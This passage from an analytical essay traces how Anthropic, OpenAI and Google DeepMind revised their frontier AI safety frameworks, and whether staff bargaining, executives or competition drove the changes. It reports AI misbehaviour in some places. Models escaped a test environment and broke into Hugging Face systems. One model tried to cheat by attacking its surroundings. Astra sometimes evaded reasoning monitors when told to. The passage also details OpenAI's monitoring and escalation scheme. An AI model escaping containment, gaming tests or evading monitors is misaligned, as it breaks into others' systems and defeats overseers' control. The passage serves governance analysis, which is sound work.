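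| 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose redactions | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see full reports |

### The first rewrite

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. According to Williams and Freund, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

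Version 2.0 kept the promise but widened the exception. The earlier version had required a rival to be about to cause a catastrophe. Now Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that from then on all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, though many readers didn't notice because the exception was in a footnote.

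Anthropic loosened one threshold and added another. Under version 1.0, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3 protection, and made it a checkpoint that only prompts more tests. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

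Anthropic also gave itself much more discretion over testing. The first version specified figures, such as how much computing power researchers should use to draw out a model's abilities. It also required a safety margin: a model that passed had to be some way short of the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The new version called instead for a convincing case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. In return, staff had to write up the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the company had to seek internal criticism and outside expert advice.

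Besides the late tests and the missing techniques, Anthropic admitted two more lapses at the time. It had replaced the tasks it used to test autonomy without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required an amendment, and in one area its tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic began to track the missing techniques and responded to the other three lapses by changing the policy's text.

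To some extent, Anthropic was changing its rules to match what its staff were already doing, but this mainly meant the people who ran the tests. Anthropic doesn't mention any complaints about these rules from product or sales staff.

### Two small revisions in 2025

Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into a lower one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

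In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said thresholds don't naturally come in neat levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Within two months it activated ASL-3, at which point the old commitment would have required it to have defined the tests for ASL-4.

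Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a single footnote, about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. It thereby adopted the easier standard, settling the disagreement among staff that Karnofsky described. Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month.

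The company defended the change by looking at how a catastrophe might happen. For biological and similar weapons, it worried most about many people getting access to an unguarded model, and thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For AI research, the main fear was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

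This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online, giving a great many people an unguarded copy. Karnofsky gives a more practical reason for the easier standard. He thinks stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. If that influenced the revision, Anthropic lowered the requirement partly because it couldn't meet it, but its published explanation is only about risk.

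This is the clearest case among the revisions of a safeguard being weakened just before it took effect. The change probably most directly helped the security staff who had to meet the standard, and perhaps researchers who would otherwise have faced tighter access controls.

### What replaced the promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic still did something close to this when it published a report on the risk of sabotage that day, having already promised such reports for its strongest new models.

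Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. It also removed the central promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that Anthropic would not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

What remains of that promise depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model past the new AI research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard and the burden is manageable, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

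The first two conditions will seldom hold. Anthropic would have to be well ahead, or know that all of its relevant rivals were careful. A single careless rival would release it from the second promise. Karnofsky concedes that commitments about competitors mostly signal intentions. He thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. If a dangerous model were ready before its safeguards and nobody knew what competitors were doing, the old policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back. The new policy allows Anthropic to go ahead once it has explained the risk and obtained the necessary approvals.

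The rewrite also changed which dangers the policy covers. It added sabotage by AI systems with extensive access inside a company. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as something to investigate. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to reach catastrophic scale. Mowshowitz, reading the company's August 2026 report, still found it odd to leave hacking out of the main threats.

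Some of the new requirements are stricter than anything in the old policy. Risk Reports cover certain models that Anthropic uses only internally, which matters because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had passed it. For example, the biological risk that had led it to activate ASL-3 was still unclear in early 2026. Second, governments had become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety. Third, the strongest safeguards seemed very hard or even impossible for one company to achieve alone.

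Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. It decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy. A company under pressure from its own departments might well have done it anyway, since few outsiders would have noticed.

In the new policy, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. Jared Kaplan, a founder who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, similarly told *Time* magazine that he didn't think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on.

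Karnofsky says the change was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws, and that neither a new danger nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. He never saw voluntary pauses as a main purpose of these policies, and he doesn't think a company like Anthropic should slow down alone when others won't. Regardless of those views, he would have objected to some of the old requirements because he thought they distorted the company's work.

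Karnofsky says that staff inside Anthropic had pursued ASL-3 with urgency, but the goals for ASL-4 felt "daunting and abstract". They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security a little at a time and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something that amounted to one.

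The pressure he felt to judge models below the thresholds came from the consequences of an honest answer. He doesn't say that any manager or department applied it. Someone who feared for the company's future could have felt the same pressure without having any colleagues to satisfy.

### A year of argument and a test of what was doable

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. The push took a year, and he wishes it had gone much faster. When asked what a promise is worth if the company can revise it at any time, he replied that "anytime" didn't remotely describe his experience.

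Two smaller revisions passed during the first few months of that year, which suggests that colleagues or directors were protecting the promise to pause more than the rest of the policy. But a full rewrite also takes longer for ordinary reasons. Anthropic also had to write its first Risk Report and first set of safety goals, which it published with the rewrite. Karnofsky showed early versions to people in private and got many questions about how the announcement would sound to various audiences, so work on presentation may have taken up some of the year.

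He doesn't identify anyone who opposed the rewrite or say what they wanted. He would like future revisions to meet some friction, but somewhat less than this one did.

Karnofsky and his colleagues asked whether each new safety goal was doable, and in what circumstances the company might regret committing to it because the same effort would have reduced more risk elsewhere. Karnofsky compares setting achievable goals to running five kilometres: he thinks he would run faster trying to beat his own best time than trying to set a world record.

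The comparison works if the runner controls the distance, but less well if preventing a disaster requires a certain level of protection, because beating last year's time may not be enough. Karnofsky partly accepts this, as he never believed that voluntary policies could make the overall risk very low.

Early results suggest that the goals varied a lot in difficulty. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic had met two of them. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

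In February, Anthropic set a harder goal, which was to develop an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared its results with the outside testers' results, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. The staff consulted about this goal did not limit it to something the company already knew how to do.

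### How outsiders judged it

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They feared that without its promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. But they decided that the Risk Reports and published goals partly made up for its loss.

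Critics still had a serious complaint about accountability, because Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the very high AI research threshold and leaves out important information.

Anthropic invited some review before it had to. The first was METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Under the old system, readers would have seen less of the argument and had less to criticise.

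Other critics focused more on the broken promise than on the new documents. Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on it. Some critics thought Anthropic had let the public believe the promise was firmer than the footnote made it, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct this impression. One reader of Karnofsky's essay had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments eventually, but was saddened to see Karnofsky, like Dario Amodei, avoid responsibility for the lack of government regulation.

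None of these critics blamed a particular department. If sales or product staff had demanded the change, outsiders would have had no obvious way to know.

### Defining the threshold, then crossing it

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and repeatedly revisited the threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 had described an AI system that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace of progress.

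The first is much harder to reach, as Cotra (2026) shows with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so to double the overall pace, better methods would have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would have crossed the threshold on the reading Anthropic rejected, but would still be far from it on the one it chose.

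Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again by excluding cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without the tools, they could be said to have doubled it. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. Anthropic says this idea has been hard to put into measurable terms. All three changes to the threshold in 2026 made it harder to cross, although Anthropic presents the last two as clarifications.

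The other revisions were more varied. In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it to, and in version 3.2 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which now describes a model that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in a well-funded weapons project. Version 3.4 allowed Risk Reports to be up to 30 days out of date when published, but required Anthropic to say so if it removed anything from the public version.

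Anthropic eventually declared that it had crossed the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

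Outsiders had already suspected this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and argued that the threshold, as Anthropic defined it, had been crossed. METR had found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, though most of the evidence it considered most informative is secret.

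Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once telling the truth no longer meant it had to pause. The November declaration fits that prediction but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons not to mislead investors. METR was also scrutinizing the company.

The declaration also shows how much the rewrite mattered. The old policy had a very similar threshold, and Karnofsky says that crossing it would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own. If Anthropic had kept that requirement, it would probably have taken effect within nine months of the rewrite.

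Instead, the company chose its own response, the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported. Under the old policy, the pause would have covered training as well as release and lasted until the safeguards were adequate. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei wrote that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry needed to slow down.

### Staff, executives or rivals

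The strongest sign that staff protected the old promise is that removing it took a year. Under Tsebelis's theory, we would expect such a delay if several people could block the change, but one reluctant chief executive or board could also have caused it. Either way, Anthropic removed the promise before it was tested.

The rest of the policy has been easy to change. Anthropic issued five versions in less than five months in 2026. If many departments had held vetoes, it would probably have struggled to revise the policy that often, so these revisions look more like the work of a few people with authority.

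There is better evidence that the policy had to be acceptable to the people carrying it out. Anthropic relaxed the testing schedule after it found that testers were rushing, chose the security standard that Karnofsky thought achievable, and asked those involved whether its new goals were doable. In each case, the people whose limits mattered were largely safety, security and research staff. If the need for agreement weakened the policy, most of the documented weakening came from them, and there is no comparable account of a commercial team getting a rule weakened.

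Executives and competition explain more of Anthropic's public statements than the need for internal agreement does. Kaplan justified the largest change by pointing to rivals. But Karnofsky said he wanted to fix the policy's design and didn't see competition as a new development. Executives may still have agreed to his proposal because of competition.

Anthropic dropped the duty to define ASL-4 tests shortly before it would have applied, narrowed ASL-3 security in the month that it took effect, and gave up its promise to pause at a time when its leaders expected to need it within two years. This timing fits three explanations. Executives may have loosened rules that were about to become a burden. Staff may have agreed to distant rules without much thought and objected once they had to follow them. Or people may only discover what is wrong with a rule when they try to apply it.

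A draft of version 3.0 from the summer of 2025 would help show whether the year of internal argument changed the policy's content. If the draft dropped the promise to pause but contained no Risk Reports, someone inside Anthropic probably demanded the reports in return. If it already contained the reports, the argument may have done little except delay the release.

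## What OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions show

OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for the same customers and researchers, but they have different leaders and approve safety policies differently. Similar revisions at all three companies would therefore suggest that competition drove the changes, while varied revisions would suggest that bargaining among staff did. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, revised it in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework again. Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework at least three times since May 2024.

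### OpenAI's first revision

OpenAI (2023) labelled the first version of its safety policy a beta. It covered hacking, persuasion, a model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each area, staff would rate a model as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or below.

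In 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work. This made little difference, because a model below the high level could be released under either version. The changes as a whole were mixed, although OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it was strengthening its requirements.

| Measure | Stricter | Looser |
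|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Lower "Critical" threshold for hacking | No tracking of persuasion; self-copying, nuclear and radiological risks only studied; higher "Critical" threshold for AI research |
| Safeguards | Protection against a model that misbehaves inside the company; separate tests of each safeguard | No yearly emergency drills |
| Firmness | None | Exception for rivals' behaviour; outside audits only when OpenAI thinks them warranted |
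| Discretion | Written reports on abilities and safeguards | No fixed trigger for tests during training |

Under the beta, a model reached the critical threshold for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects without human help. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, so a model reaches the threshold sooner. In both versions, a model can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

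The threshold for AI research moved the other way. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, or if it could survive and copy itself outside the company's control. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman AI researcher or major model improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Self-copying became a subject for further study. Anthropic had made a similar change to its rule on self-copying six months earlier.

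OpenAI also made a smaller change to its biology threshold. The beta rated a model High if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one. The 2025 version counts a new threat only if it is highly dangerous, and it rates a model that could help an expert develop one as Critical. A model that helped experts design weaker new threats could therefore fall below both thresholds.

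OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which is closer than biological weapons to the everyday use of a commercial chatbot. Product staff may therefore have welcomed the change, but there is no record that they asked for it.

Some of the new rules on safeguards are clearly better. Under the beta, OpenAI would check its safeguards by rerunning its ability tests on the protected model, an approach it later called "flawed". A model that refuses a dangerous question can look safe until somebody finds a wording that gets round the refusal. Staff must now identify each way that severe harm could happen and test the safeguards against it.

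The end of the emergency drills is more directly relevant to internal agreement. OpenAI had planned to hold them at least once a year, partly to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", so it evidently expected such pressures when it wrote the beta. OpenAI says it now focuses on continuously attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. This is probably a better way to find a faulty filter, but it doesn't test whether managers would hold back a valuable launch.

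### Tests that keep up with releases

OpenAI made the 2025 revision partly because it could now release better models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with occasional slower studies to check them.

Under the beta, OpenAI would test models before, during and after training, including whenever their effective compute more than doubled. It would also test versions specially trained for misuse. The 2025 framework requires automated tests before release and lets OpenAI tailor its other tests. It mentions training models for misuse only for cases such as when the company plans to publish a model's weights.

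The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

This is the clearest sign in OpenAI's framework that its release schedule influenced its safety rules, but it doesn't show that product managers demanded the change. The testers themselves had good reason to want automation. Anthropic's testers, in a similar position, had struggled with a three-month schedule. Automated tests can also run more often, which helps if they measure the right things.

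OpenAI's request that its advisers keep their recommendations targeted and non-disruptive was already in the beta, which also described a pause as a last resort. That wording might also look like a concession to product teams, but if anyone bargained for it, they did so before the first version came out.

### The clause on rivals

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no exception for rivals' behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI added one that lets it relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, provided that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

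The requirement to stay more protective than the rival isn't very demanding if the rival has no protection. But it limits a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI relaxes its filters until they are only slightly stricter than a careless competitor's. If the competitor has the same clause, it can't use OpenAI as an excuse to relax further, because OpenAI is still more careful.

Whether OpenAI could use the clause depends mainly on the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise. Suppose a rival offers a model that gives anyone unrestricted help with hacking. Most attackers would already be using it, so OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own filters would add little risk. If the rival's model were slower or less capable, relaxing them could add a lot.

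Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this changes the group's judgment. A rival's carelessness could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the exception.

OpenAI's main public posts about its Astra model never cite the exception.

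### An escape and a test result

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

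OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on advanced models in use inside the company and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The resulting gap resembles the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. In both cases, staff had built a safeguard but hadn't applied it where they didn't expect trouble, and nothing suggests that anyone had negotiated for the omission.

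OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff reviewed the work item by item and let each item resume once it was secure enough. For two weeks, OpenAI also did no reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, on the latest models it planned to release. In early August, technical staff said at a security conference that testing had slowed during the upgrades, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

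On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It announced this the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

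These events led to separate restrictions. The break-in prompted the two-week pause, before OpenAI had said anything about a Critical threshold. The stricter rules for Astra followed the test result and relied on a threshold that OpenAI had written more than a year earlier. So the written policy contributed to the stricter rules, although it had not prompted the pause.

On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also greatly expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

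If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The default is therefore to pause if the teams disagree, and a researcher who wants to continue must persuade the others that nothing is wrong.

OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although the figure varies. That is far less than a fifth of the company's total computing power, but researchers could have used it for experiments.

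### From warning to release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model for hacking. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra, and did so two days later.

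The company had some evidence for this. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

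OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It also extended the monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. Product staff probably didn't welcome these measures, but OpenAI adopted them anyway.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was making large sacrifices for a safeguard that had become less reliable against Astra, though it also had other protections.

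### The rule for Critical models

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate controls, but in August the company halted only part of the work on Astra. It could defend this by saying that it hadn't yet declared the model Critical and that it let work continue only under the new controls. By the time it declared Astra Critical, it had specified those controls and judged them adequate.

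Outsiders have no agreed standard for checking this. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards are for High models, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Astra apparently became Critical before that update, and OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it released the model.

OpenAI said in August that it would "evolve" its safety framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite and reported that OpenAI didn't see its new measures as simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

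OpenAI did not seem to have published the new framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists no new version among the items from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but this is an article and not a revised framework.

OpenAI's practice therefore became stricter much faster than its written policy did. Like Anthropic's voluntary pause, the new monitoring isn't a promise until the company adds it to that policy.

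### Google DeepMind's revisions

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, set thresholds for autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research. It also described increasing levels of security and of protection against misuse, but didn't yet specify which level each threshold required.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold. This made the policy more specific but not much firmer. The company said that some protections do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that whether it adopted the framework's measures itself might depend on what others did. It also dropped its separate threshold for a model that could acquire resources and keep copies of itself running.

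Google DeepMind's exception for rivals is broader than OpenAI's, because it comes without comparable conditions.

Google DeepMind widened its policy in September 2025. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models able to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The 2026 version still lets the company depart from its recommended security levels.

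### What a shock can change

The events at OpenAI suggest that companies can adopt burdensome safeguards. But a more careful version of the dilution argument could still be right, because a big enough shock can change what everyone is willing to accept.

In the earlier worked example, when growing risk raised product staff's preferred level to 5, they still blocked anything stricter than a 6. If an incident had pushed their preference to 7, they would have accepted anything up to 8. A break-in at another company could easily have this effect, because it raises the prospect of lawsuits and lost customers, which gives even people who care mainly about sales a reason to want better protection.

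An incident also settles some arguments. Before July, a researcher could have called universal monitoring a waste of computing power, and nobody could easily have proved otherwise. After the incident, the safety team could point to an unmonitored model that had escaped.

The same events also fit the view that executives make the decisions. A chief executive who had read the incident report could have ordered every pause without consulting any department. The speed of the decisions also suggests this, since OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra within a day of reaching it. But the framework has a fast track for emergencies, and even organisations that normally seek consensus can act quickly in a crisis.

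The slow rewrite fits theories of consensus better. OpenAI imposed new controls in days and weeks, but it had apparently not published a new framework more than three months after promising one. Departments may be arguing over what should become permanent. The drafters may also be waiting to learn which controls work, or the lawyers may be checking every sentence.

Competition doesn't explain the pauses well. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pauses had hurt its competitive position. It also reports OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and fear of this may have kept the pauses short. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

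A legal duty doesn't obviously explain the pauses either. OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. Its highest tier for hacking is defined almost the same way as the Critical threshold, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that tier.

The events reveal least about buy-in. Moving research into safer systems took a lot of engineering, which a half-hearted team could have done badly, but OpenAI has not said how willingly its researchers did it. OpenAI also disputes a report that it had broken up its Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) examines that report.

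### Similar clauses at different companies

Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024. Google DeepMind made its measures partly dependent on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its exception in April. The three companies have different leaders and cultures, but they made similar changes within about six months.

The three companies reached the same result at the same time, as one would expect if competition drives their policies. Three separate rounds of internal bargaining seem unlikely to have matched by coincidence. But all three companies have product staff who want to launch and researchers who want computing power, so similar bargaining could produce similar clauses.

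The companies also read one another's policies. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Once one respected company had written an exception for rivals, drafters elsewhere could propose one more easily, though some may simply have thought it was a good idea.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks it tracks five months later. They faced the same competitors, so competition alone can't explain both decisions. Part of the explanation may be the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, which included harmful manipulation among the risks to assess.

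In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests, Axios reported. Yet Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When Anthropic did announce a pause that year, it held back general releases, whereas OpenAI had interrupted training and then released Astra. The incidents may have differed in seriousness, but the companies faced much the same competition, so their responses probably depended partly on something internal, which could have been their staff, their leaders or how good their safeguards already were.

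## What current and former staff report

If internal factors explain why OpenAI and Anthropic reacted differently to similar incidents, the people who worked there are best placed to identify them. Many have spoken publicly since 2023, mostly about OpenAI and often as they were leaving. Hardly any have tried to explain how their company writes its safety framework. Their accounts of launches, computing power and dismissals are indirect evidence of who wins arguments about safety.

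### The staff letter of November 2023

The best-known case of staff defeating their superiors followed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman. The directors had acted partly out of concern about how the company was run. Employees signed a letter telling them to reinstate Altman and resign, and said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Counts of the signatures differ because about 500 people had signed when the letter became public and more signed during the day. Gizmodo reports that 739 people signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to remove Altman. OpenAI then had about 770 employees, so roughly 19 in 20 signed.

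Many of the employees who signed the letter had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, about three times OpenAI's value earlier that year, and the deal looked unlikely to go through without Altman. Toner later said that staff had also heard the company would end unless Altman returned, and that people were afraid to oppose him. Employees could therefore have signed out of loyalty, fear or self-interest, and in the letter itself they accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission.

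This surprised the directors. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

The letter worked as an informal veto because nearly everyone signed it and another employer was ready to hire them. Many of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024, but they left a few at a time.

### Losing arguments about priorities

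Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. They had jointly led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of highly capable AI. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

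The shortage of computing power is the most concrete part of this complaint because OpenAI had publicly pledged a specific amount. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus*, argued that the company had not honoured the pledge. People familiar with the team told Fortune that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using 20%. Other researchers wanted the same chips, so the dispute was partly between departments, but by these accounts the company's leaders decided who got them.

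Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the month before Leike, described a more gradual change. He told Fortune in August 2024 that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "increasingly marginalized". About half of the roughly thirty people who had worked on it were gone by then, and he thought they had given up individually. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. This is one of the few accounts of another department prevailing over safety researchers, though it concerns publications and not the safety framework. Kokotajlo thought Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had been consolidating power since the failed dismissal, but he admitted he couldn't see what was happening behind the scenes.

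*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) comes closer to describing bargaining. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer until she left in September 2024, had been adjudicating between safety researchers and the commercial team. She apparently heard both sides and then ruled, so they were consulted but did not have to agree. This suggests that a safety team's success might depend a good deal on who adjudicates.

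Miles Brundage, the departing expert in Meyer's headline, had led a team advising OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for highly capable AI. He said he wanted more freedom to publish. He also urged his former colleagues to keep speaking their minds, warning that OpenAI wouldn't make the right decisions if it succumbed to groupthink. He worried that people would agree too readily, which is a different problem from safety staff having to make concessions to colleagues who disagree.

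### Tests that had to fit the launch

Staff complaints about testing are more directly relevant to safety frameworks, because a threshold has little effect if nobody has time to check whether a model has crossed it.

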